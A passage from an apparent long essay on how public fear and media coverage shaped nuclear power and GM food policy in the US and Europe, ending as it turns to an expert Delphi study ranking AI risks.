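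Polls showed that American opposition to nuclear reactors rose after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and fell back within about two months, as coverage declined. Opposition rose again in October and November, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident and the story returned to the news. There had been no second accident, so something else must have caused the second rise. It could have been the volume of coverage, as Mazur believed, or the commission's findings about the industry.

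In a 1989 study, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns from 1945 until after Chernobyl, and compared them with opinion polls. They looked for recurring interpretations, which they called packages. In the 1950s and 1960s nearly all coverage presented nuclear power as progress. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in October 1966, the press paid little attention. In the 1970s other interpretations became common, including that the technology had escaped human control and that its owners were accountable to nobody.

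By the time of Three Mile Island, journalists therefore had a different way to interpret an accident. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes a *Time* cover with an ominous picture of the reactor and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", followed by years of reports on construction flaws and bad management at other plants. Three Mile Island was also a more public emergency than the accident near Detroit, so the change in interpretation can't explain all the extra attention. Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, and did not claim that coverage caused the change in opinion.

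Chernobyl might seem to offer a better test, because fallout, official advice and public reactions all differed between countries. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) charted the connections between these three and called the accident the "largest uncontrolled experiment in risk perception and management ever conducted".

The experiment was uncontrolled because a country with more fallout could also have more news coverage and different official advice, so nobody could isolate the effect of any one factor.

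Surveys that begin before an accident give stronger evidence of cause. *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on american attitudes* used three survey waves from an American online panel: one in early 2010, one after that year's Deepwater Horizon oil spill and one just after Fukushima. This design lets researchers compare people who followed an accident closely with people who did not. But people choose how much news to follow, and those who already worry about reactors may follow more.

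*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that less than a year after the accident, Swiss news stories about the benefits of nuclear energy had returned to roughly their earlier level, although attention to its dangers remained high. By then the Swiss government had already decided to phase out nuclear power.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered close to fifty reactors a year at the peak in 1973–74, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. They ordered only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders collapsed about four years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused the collapse.

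Slower growth in electricity demand is one rival explanation for the reactor cancellations. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American demand had grown by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years, roughly the time it took to plan and build a reactor. Growth then fell to less than half that rate. At 2.5% a year, demand rises by 28% in ten years, so a utility that had planned for a doubling would need less than a third of the extra capacity. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in this period, which fear of meltdowns can't explain.

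Interest rates also rose steeply during the 1970s, and they matter more for a reactor than for most power stations because its owner borrows so much before selling any electricity. A utility that borrows $100 million at the end of each year for ten years would owe about $260 million in interest by the time the plant opens if the rate is 5%, and about $755 million if it is 12%.

Reactors also became far more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, even without interest.

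Cost was partly linked to public opinion, however. The Hoover Institution essay emphasises the environmental movement, which grew rapidly from around 1970. A 1971 court ruling forced regulators to review each plant's environmental effects, and safety rules multiplied during the decade. Opponents could therefore raise the price of a reactor without persuading a majority of voters. But new rules can't explain why demand for electricity slowed, and demand and finance fit the timing of the collapse better than public fear does.

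Ramana (2011), a critic of nuclear power, wrote that most Americans had consistently opposed new reactors since the 1980s and that, "not coincidentally", there had been practically no nuclear construction since Three Mile Island. But that majority formed after orders for new reactors had stopped, and utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun. Of the 94 reactors operating in the United States in 2025, 44 had started up in the 1980s, and the number of operating reactors peaked at 111 in 1990, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

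Three Mile Island probably did more to prevent a recovery in reactor orders than to cause their collapse. Stricter rules after the accident added to the cost of unfinished plants, and local resistance gave utilities another reason not to order new ones. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still ranked public opposition among the most prominent obstacles to building reactors, and also described cost control and good regulation as challenges.

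### Germany's exit

German voters influenced policy more directly, through political parties. The Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 as opponents of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the Social Democrats also adopted a phase-out policy. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and reached an agreement with the utilities in June 2000. It allowed each reactor to generate about 32 years' worth of electricity, so the last ones would close in the early 2020s.

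In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors, by eight years for the older ones and fourteen for the rest. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Later that month the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a state government for the first time. That summer parliament permanently closed eight reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the other nine. The energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

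Fukushima returned Germany to roughly the timetable of its original nuclear exit, which came from an election and a negotiation fourteen years after Chernobyl. News of Fukushima also reached every other country with reactors, but Britain, Finland, China and India kept their plans to build. The accident mattered most where organised parties already wanted to end nuclear power.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, used hourly power-plant data to estimate what would have happened had the closed reactors kept running. It estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). This implies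 a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life.

In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by pollution. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier, higher estimate. Some of the reactors would have closed within a few years anyway under the 2000 agreement, so not all of the cost was due to the reaction to Fukushima.

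The three economists concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. If a major accident would cost Germany €1 trillion, the closures would have to prevent one with a yearly probability of about 1 in 333 to justify a cost of €3 billion a year, or 1 in 125 to justify €8 billion. Those probabilities are very high for one country's reactors. Someone who gives catastrophes more than proportional weight could accept a lower probability, but would still have to explain why about a thousand less visible deaths a year, if the earlier estimate is right, should count for so little.

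### Fear and building in France

Public fear did not stop France from building many reactors. The government began a huge programme in 1974, after the oil crisis, and by the early 1990s reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Many observers assumed that the French were simply less afraid. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) cite a 1991 article that described an atmosphere of acceptance in France, but surveys of French people contradicted it.

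In *Nuclear power and the public*, Slovic, Flynn and colleagues (2000) compared public views in France and the United States. The French saw the risks of nuclear power as at least as great as Americans did. They also trusted experts and the authorities more, which is puzzling because people with more trust saw less risk within each country. Trust may have made the French more willing to leave nuclear decisions to officials without making them feel safer.

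French institutions also gave opponents fewer opportunities to challenge nuclear power. A state-owned company, Électricité de France, built the reactors to a few standard designs, and the government adopted the 1974 plan without a vote in parliament. American opponents could challenge dozens of utilities before state commissions and in court. France also had little oil or gas, so it had more to gain from nuclear power.

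The surveys date from the early 1990s, when most of the French reactors were already running, so they can't show how afraid people were in 1974. They do show that a country can run a large nuclear industry for years while its people remain worried about it. In the Netherlands, by contrast, Wiegman and colleagues reported that almost 90% of the Dutch opposed new nuclear plants, and the government built none. Whether public fear stops reactors can therefore depend on the political system.

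The French still combine worry about nuclear power with support for it. In a November 2024 survey for France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR (2025), 48% of respondents favoured new plants and 25% opposed them. Yet respondents chose nuclear plants more often than any other kind of installation as the most likely source of a serious accident in France, and only 7% thought an accident on the scale of Fukushima "not at all likely" there. In the same survey, only 4% chose nuclear risks as the country's most worrying issue, far fewer than chose the cost of living (Lutun, 2025, *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français*).

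### Opinion and policy since 2020

Support for nuclear power has grown in several countries. In France, the share of people who call it an asset rose from 47% in 2019 to 61% in 2025, according to Ipsos' *Les Français et le Nucléaire* (2026), a poll for the nuclear fuel company Orano. Ipsos interviewed people by telephone in 2019 and online from 2021, which may explain part of the rise. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

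American poll results depend heavily on the question and the pollster. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* put support for using nuclear energy at 61% in March 2025, while Bisconti Research (2026) found 77% on a very similar question a year later. Support is much lower when people have to choose priorities or imagine a reactor nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed a plant in their own area. Local opposition was 63% in 2001 (Gallup, 2026, full results).

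People seem to have changed their minds about the benefits more than about the danger. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon and only 13% said it was safe, while 44% of opponents gave safety as their main reason. In *Nuclear Cognition*, de Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do, and that most people rarely think about nuclear power at all. The rise in support during the 2020s energy crisis fits Slovic and colleagues' suggestion that a shortage might win people over, though climate policy and demand from AI data centres also changed in those years.

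Governments have also moved to support nuclear power. President Trump issued four executive orders to expand nuclear capacity, and Congress preserved many of the industry's tax incentives in July 2025. Technology companies want to reopen closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The U.S. parties now differ less on nuclear power than on other energy sources. In March 2026, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). In France, a government council on nuclear policy reaffirmed in March 2026 that nuclear electricity was essential to the country's sovereignty, according to Orano's *French nuclear industry stakeholders welcome the outcomes*.

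Several countries have also abandoned plans to give up nuclear power. Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden now intend to build reactors or run existing ones for longer, according to the Hungarian think tank Századvég. Italy, which voted against nuclear power in referendums after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, plans to build reactors again. Spain still intends to close its reactors, but that policy has been less certain since a major power cut in 2025. Even in Austria, which has never operated a nuclear power station, the share of people who reject nuclear power fell from 78% in 2016 to 43%.

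These reversals suggest that public fear does not make a policy permanent, but they took a long time. Sweden voted in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, to phase out its reactors, and Italy closed its last ones in 1990. Fear of accidents has also outlasted many of the policies it encouraged, so a government can change its policy while much of the gap between specialists and the public remains. Rebuilding a closed industry is harder than changing the law. Some German politicians want to restart the country's most recently closed reactors, but the owners have already begun to dismantle them.

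## Genetically modified food in Europe

Reactor accidents make it hard to tell whether people turned against nuclear power because of the accidents themselves or the news coverage of them. GM food is a simpler case because it had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996, and the first American GM soya reached European ports that autumn. Support for GM food then fell sharply across much of Europe, although nobody had confirmed a case of GM food on sale making people ill.

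### European opinion and the scientific reviews

The European Commission, the EU's executive, tracks public opinion through surveys called Eurobarometers. Between 1996 and 2010, five of them asked whether people agreed that GM food should be encouraged. No later survey can be compared with these five. The Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), written by a team under the social psychologist George Gaskell, gives the share who agreed in each country, leaving out people with no opinion.

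| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 53% | 52% | 27% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Italy | 51% | 42% | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

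*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that the EU average fell from 50% to 26% over these years. The EU grew from 15 to 27 members in the same period, so the two figures cover different populations. Enlargement doesn't explain the fall, though, because a simple average of the 15 older members drops almost as far, from about 50% to 28%.

In a 2010 survey, 23% of Europeans wanted GM food encouraged, 61% did not and 16% didn't know. The survey's commentary gives the first two figures as 27% and 57%, but its chart shows that those are from 2005. In a separate 2005 Eurobarometer, 54% agreed that GM food is dangerous, according to *GM food is dangerous say majority of Europeans* (2005) by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM.

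Ichim argues that Europeans have since become much more relaxed about GM food. The share worried about GM ingredients in food was 63% in 2005 and 66% in 2010, but only 27% were concerned in 2019. Most of this apparent drop could come from a change in the question. The earlier surveys asked people how worried they were about each item on a list, which measures a risk level. The later ones asked people which topics they had heard of and then which of those concerned them most, which is closer to a risk ranking. Someone who worries about GM ingredients but worries more about pesticides could count as concerned in 2010 and unconcerned in 2019.

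In the latest survey of this kind, the European Food Safety Authority's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), 25% of respondents chose GM ingredients as a main concern, compared with 39% for pesticide residues, the top choice. Only 59% had heard of GM ingredients in food, so roughly two in five of those who knew about the topic chose it. GM food has a modest place in Europeans' ranking of food risks, but these figures don't measure whether people now think it is safe.

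The best-known comparison of public and scientific opinion on GM food comes from the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2014, and published the results in January 2015. Of the scientists, 88% considered GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, the widest gap in the survey. A majority of the public, 57%, called it unsafe. On nuclear power, 65% of the scientists and 45% of the public favoured building more plants.

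The association's members come from every branch of science, so most of the 88% were probably not plant geneticists or toxicologists. The public's answers also depended on the options offered. When Pew asked Americans in 2016 whether GM food was better or worse for health than other food, or no different, 39% chose "worse".

No comparable survey covers European scientists, so the evidence on their views comes mainly from official reviews. In 2010 the European Commission summarised a decade of research it had funded and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. But in the 2010 Eurobarometer, most people with a science degree were unwilling to support the development of GM food. The question was about encouraging GM food, so they may have thought it safe but pointless.

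The most thorough review came from the US National Academies in 2016. A committee of 20 specialists examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones. The committee also compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM ingredients since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where few people had. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies that it could link to GM food. Comparing whole countries would probably have revealed a large effect but could have missed a small one.

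The committee was less positive about the benefits. It found no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields, and it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem for farmers. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops themselves had damaged the environment. In 2003, British field trials had identified one environmental risk. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while GM maize fields had more. The herbicides that farmers could spray on each crop caused these differences, not the altered genes.

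Some scientists disputed that there was a consensus on the safety of GM food. In *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015), the ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and her co-authors published a statement with more than 300 signatures. The signatories argued that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to establish whether GM food was safe, that nobody had done epidemiological studies of people who ate it, and that researchers' links to industry could bias results.

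Alessandro Nicolia and colleagues reviewed 1,783 publications from the previous ten years and found no significant hazard directly connected with GM crops. The National Academies' disease comparison later added some population evidence, though it did not follow individuals. In 2017 Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov re-analysed several well-known studies that had reported harm, and found that the original researchers had compared many measurements without allowing for chance. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

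The Hilbeck statement shows that dissent exists, but its signatures don't measure how common that dissent is. Pew's sample gives a better estimate, at least for America, and 11% of the scientists in it called GM food unsafe. So the gap between scientists and the public is real and large, and it concerns the safety of eating GM food much more than its usefulness.

### The Pusztai affair and the British newspapers

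In August 1998 the British television programme *World in Action* interviewed Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen. Pusztai had fed rats experimental potatoes containing a snowdrop gene for a protein toxic to insects. He said that the rats' growth and immune systems had suffered, and that it was unfair to use fellow citizens as guinea pigs. The results were unreviewed and unpublished. Within days the institute suspended Pusztai and stopped him from talking to the press. It later announced that an internal audit had found the data did not support his claims.

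In February 1999 more than twenty scientists from several countries came to Pusztai's defence, and newspapers could now report that a whistleblower had been silenced. The Royal Society reported in June that the experiments were flawed in design, execution and analysis, and that nobody should draw conclusions from them. *The Lancet* still published part of the work in October, in a paper by Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen. It described changes in the gut lining of rats fed for ten days, with six rats on each diet.

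The *Daily Mail*, the *Express* and the *Independent on Sunday* all campaigned against GM food in 1999. Front-page stories presented a weak experiment on a potato that no shop had ever sold as evidence against GM technology as a whole. After the prime minister, Tony Blair, said that he was happy to eat GM food, the *Mirror* pictured him on its front page as Frankenstein's monster, with the headline "The Prime Monster".

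The controversy seems to have put shoppers off GM food. Sainsbury's and Safeway had sold well over a million cans of the GM tomato purée, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. Sales fell as the controversy grew, and the supermarkets stopped stocking it in 1999. But retailers had begun to move away from GM ingredients before Pusztai spoke. In March 1998, the frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove them from its own-brand products.

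Eurobarometer surveys suggest that the British campaigns, though unusually fierce, had little lasting effect on support for GM food. British support fell by 15 points between 1996 and 1999, but it also fell by 15 points in France and by 28 in Greece, where British newspapers were not widely read. British support then partly recovered, and by 2010 it was the highest of any country in the survey, at 44%. The comparison is rough and doesn't rule out a general effect of the media, because France and Greece had their own news about GM food and the Pusztai story was reported abroad.

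*Worlds Apart?* (1999), a paper in *Science* by Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues, compared Europe with the United States using a 1996 European survey, a 1997 American one and newspaper coverage from 1984 to 1996. Europeans were more opposed to GM food, but the researchers did not find that a more hostile press explained the difference. Coverage had grown faster in Europe, which fits Allan Mazur's idea that the amount of coverage can raise opposition whatever its tone. Americans also expressed more trust in their food regulators. The study ended before the British campaigns began, and it compared too few places to separate the effect of coverage from that of trust.

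Inaccurate reporting continued long after 1999. The Independent's *Europeans wary of GMO foods* (2010) stated that as many as 95% of Europeans rated GM food as potentially unsafe and without real benefits. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's survey that year, in which 23% wanted GM food encouraged. An error like this could lead a politician or a supermarket manager to think opposition was almost universal, even if it changed no reader's view of the food.

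### What people objected to

The claim that the news misled people implies that they objected to GM food because of false beliefs about it. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues tested this in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), a study for the European Commission known as PABE. They ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and studied what officials, companies and campaigners believed about the public.

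Participants knew little about the science and made factual mistakes, but the researchers concluded that these mistakes did not drive their concerns. Knowing more about genetics would not have answered their questions. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would profit from it and who had decided to develop it. They also asked why nobody had told them before it reached the shops, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

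The PABE team listed ten "myths" about the public that were common among officials and companies. Two of them were that sensationalist media had manipulated a gullible public and that the crisis over mad cow disease, or BSE, had caused people's distrust. The British government had assured people for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably caused a fatal human brain disease. Participants often brought up BSE, but as one example of how they thought institutions normally behaved. They expected officials to deny uncertainty and expected rules to fail in practice.

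The surveys support some of this caution about BSE. In the autumn of 1996, months after the announcement, 52% of Britons with an opinion still wanted GM food encouraged, so the crisis did not immediately turn most of them against it. On the 2010 survey's index, trust in the biotechnology industry was 62 points higher than in 1999 and trust in national regulators was 23 points higher than in 2005, but support for GM food was lower than in either year. Something other than distrust must therefore have sustained the opposition, even if distrust may have helped to start it.

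Focus groups can show how people reason but not how many people reason that way. The 2010 Eurobarometer survey found a larger role for safety than PABE's focus groups did. Perceived safety was by far the strongest predictor of support for GM food, ahead of benefits, fairness and worry. These findings may be compatible, since people who can't test food themselves may call it unsafe because they doubt the institutions that vouch for it. But people may also call GM food unsafe because they already dislike it, and the same problem affects survey ratings of dread.

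Britain held a national debate called GM Nation in the summer of 2003, with several hundred local meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said that GM crops should never be introduced, and over 90% thought that profit, rather than the public interest, drove the technology. These respondents had chosen to take part, whereas a MORI survey for the University of East Anglia that year used a representative sample. It found that 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it, with many people in between.

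The organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to hear from less committed people. These participants met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM, and then met again. They became more willing to accept that GM might have some benefits, notably in medicine and for poorer countries, but more worried about its risks. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is evidence against the idea that information alone would have calmed the public.

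There is better evidence for factual error among the strongest opponents. In surveys in the United States, France and Germany, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the people most opposed to GM food scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge and thought they understood the subject best. In 1996 only about a third of Europeans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. That share had risen slightly by 2005, while support for GM food had fallen steeply, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the decline.

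Some opponents also say that no evidence would change their minds, so correcting a newspaper report on rats would not end their opposition. In an American survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016), 64% opposed GM food, and 71% of the opponents said it should be banned whatever its risks and benefits.

Europeans accepted medical uses of the same techniques. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* reported very positive views of genetic tests and of medicines made with biotechnology, alongside opposition to GM food. People with diabetes had already used insulin from GM microbes for years. In the 2010 survey, 64% approved of gene therapy, and 53% expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next twenty years. So fear of gene technology itself can't explain the opposition to GM food, just as fear of radiation can't explain why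 people dreaded reactors but not X-rays.

A medicine has an obvious benefit for the patient, whereas the first GM crops mainly helped farmers to control weeds and insects. The PABE researchers thought this explained most of the contrast in attitudes to the two. People in their groups asked the same questions about medical uses but found the answers more convincing. The type of genetic change also mattered. In 2010, 33% supported apples with genes from other species, but 55% supported *cisgenic* apples, whose added genes come only from plants that could breed with apple trees. Both kinds offered the same resistance to disease and reduced need for pesticides.

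### From the moratorium to the 2026 regulation

A 1990 EU directive required approval for each GM crop. A company applied in one country, whose authorities assessed the risk. If other countries objected, the Commission consulted its scientific committees and put a decision to a vote of governments. Approval needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. If governments could not agree either way, the Commission could approve the crop itself. It did so for an insect-resistant maize in the winter of 1996–97, although nearly every government had objected. Austria and Luxembourg quickly banned the maize.

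The EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and the Commission chose not to override them. Ichim reports that applications for field trials of GM plants also fell, by 76% between 1998 and 2001.

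The EU wrote stricter laws during the halt. A 2001 directive required a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after approval, and renewal of each consent after at most ten years. Two regulations in 2003 made EFSA responsible for assessing the risks of GM food and animal feed. They also required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, again after governments had failed to agree.

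The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, and that nine bans by six countries broke trade rules because no proper risk assessment supported them. The EU's own scientific committees had already examined the evidence for those bans and kept their favourable opinions. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance. Its ruling is still the clearest official finding that European governments acted against the scientific advice they had commissioned.

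In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make countries justify bans on growing GM crops by reference to risk, and a new directive let governments refuse cultivation for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Within months, 17 countries and parts of two others had opted out. Other countries could still grow GM crops, but by 2018 only Spain and Portugal did, on about 121,000 hectares, 95% of them in Spain, according to Ichim. Of the 202 approvals the EU had granted by then, 199 were for food or feed, most of which it imports, and three were for cultivation.

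Newer techniques made the law harder to apply. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species, and breeders can sometimes produce the same change by older methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were GM organisms subject to the same rules. French groups led by a farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, had brought the case. The judges were interpreting the 2001 directive, which exempted only older mutation methods with a long safety record, so the ruling did not depend on any new finding of danger.

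Eight years later the EU changed the law. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a regulation on new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026. It covers plants that breeders make by editing a plant's own genes or by adding genes from plants it could breed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories:

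- **Category 1** is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most GM rules once regulators have confirmed that they qualify. Breeders must label the seed.
- **Category 2** is for plants with more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels, and countries may ban their cultivation.

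A plant can't enter category 1 if breeders have edited it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the genetic change. These two traits dominated the first generation of GM crops. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microbes.

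As of December 2026, the new regulation is in force but does not yet apply. According to the European Commission, it will apply from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and that Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic plant-breeding association, has sued with others in the EU's General Court. The older restrictions on conventional GM crops remain in place.

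### Explaining the laws

Public support for GM food in Europe is related to national law. In 2010, six EU countries banned a GM crop that the EU had approved, and another six grew GM crops. Average support for GM food was about 20% in the countries with bans and 33% in those that grew the crops. But Hungary had a ban and 32% support, while Romania grew GM maize and had 16% support. Law could also influence opinion, because people can infer from a ban that their government considers the crop dangerous.

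The United States is a more serious problem for the theory that voters' fears determined the law, because widespread concern there did not lead to laws like Europe's. In 2014, 57% of Americans called GM food unsafe, close to the 54% of Europeans who had called it dangerous in 2005. The questions and dates differ, so the two publics may not have been equally worried. Still, by 2014 American farmers used GM seed for more than 90% of their maize and soya, and Congress had not required labels on GM food.

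Retailers can turn a minority's objections into a near-total boycott. Suppose a supermarket with £100 million in annual sales could save £500,000 a year by using GM ingredients. If 5% of its customers would shop elsewhere as a result, and it earns 25p on each pound of sales, it would lose £1.25 million. It would therefore avoid GM ingredients, even though 95% of its customers would have stayed. By the end of 1999 the big British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and large food manufacturers had done the same. Most did so before the EU passed its main labelling law, so that law can't have caused their decision, although it later discouraged them from reversing it.

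Farmers then had little reason to grow crops that food companies would not buy. Britain's government conditionally approved a GM maize in March 2004, but its manufacturer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia later stopped growing GM maize voluntarily. Ichim attributes such decisions to crop prices, the scarcity of the pest that the maize resists, and discouraging paperwork. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, the campaign group GMWatch also credits consumers and the market for the near absence of GM crops in Europe.

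Campaign groups organised scattered public unease. Greenpeace activists protested against the first shipments of GM soya in 1996, and campaigners in several countries destroyed trial crops. In Austria, more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against gene technology in April 1997, over a year before Pusztai's interview. Such groups could pressure a supermarket that cared about its reputation much more easily than they could pressure a seed company that sold nothing to the public.

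Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins (2003) combined these explanations. They argued that strong public concern helped campaigners, that food retailers broke with the biotechnology firms to protect their brands, and that the EU's structure then let the stricter countries raise standards across the EU. American food companies faced less pressure and stayed allied with the seed companies, and federal agencies kept control of approvals. The theory can account for different laws on the two continents even if both publics were about equally worried.

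A competing explanation for Europe's strict GM rules is economic interest. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued that the rules could benefit European farmers, who had less to gain from the technology than their American competitors and could use the rules to keep rival crops out. The rules on animal feed fit this explanation. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it GM, and the law lets them use it and sell the meat without a label. Public fear of GM food is unlikely to have produced that exemption. But protectionism does not explain why the EU also restricted crops that some of its own farmers wanted, or why supermarkets gave up cheaper ingredients.

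National politics decided the timing. Green parties joined governments in France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. By then the EU had approved some GM crops, but others were still waiting, and a few determined governments could prevent a qualified majority. The Commission had the legal power to overrule them, but several countries had just defied its decision on maize. After 2004 it resumed approvals although governments still could not agree, which let ministers vote against GM food and blame Brussels at home when imports continued.

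The 2026 regulation is another test of these explanations, because it loosened the rules while Europeans remained wary of older GM food. Farm organisations wanted the change. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called it a "landmark decision", and ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 food and farming organisations also welcomed it. Organised interests have more influence when voters aren't paying attention, and most of the public had not noticed the subject. In EFSA's 2025 survey, only 37% had heard of new biotechnology in food production, such as genome editing, and 9% named it as a main concern.

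Public attitudes may still have limited the reform. Legislators relaxed the rules for the kinds of genetic change that Europeans had found more acceptable in 2010, and kept the old rules for plants with genes from unrelated species. They also excluded from the relaxed rules the herbicide-tolerant crops that environmental groups most disliked. However, a scientist who thinks small changes carry less risk could have recommended much the same division.

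Opposition is strongest where governments and organic farmers are on the same side. Austria voted against the regulation, and its organic farmers want it to support Slovakia's lawsuit, according to BIO AUSTRIA (2026). According to Ancsy's *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben* (2026), Hungary's environment minister opposes the regulation, but the agriculture ministry disagrees. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, explained the lawsuit by citing health worries and saying the change was only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). The PABE focus groups had raised both concerns a quarter of a century earlier.

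## How AI experts and the public rank AI risks

The argument from precedent holds only if AI experts, unlike reactor engineers and plant scientists, worry more than the public, at least about extinction, and rank extinction high among AI risks. The most detailed recent evidence on how experts rank these risks comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously in rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

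### What the Delphi panel ranked highest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The panel included academics, risk managers from large companies, government policymakers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

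The researchers presented 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, weapons and *misalignment*, which means AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with those of their designers or users. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). An expert who gave 50 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 3.7. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks.

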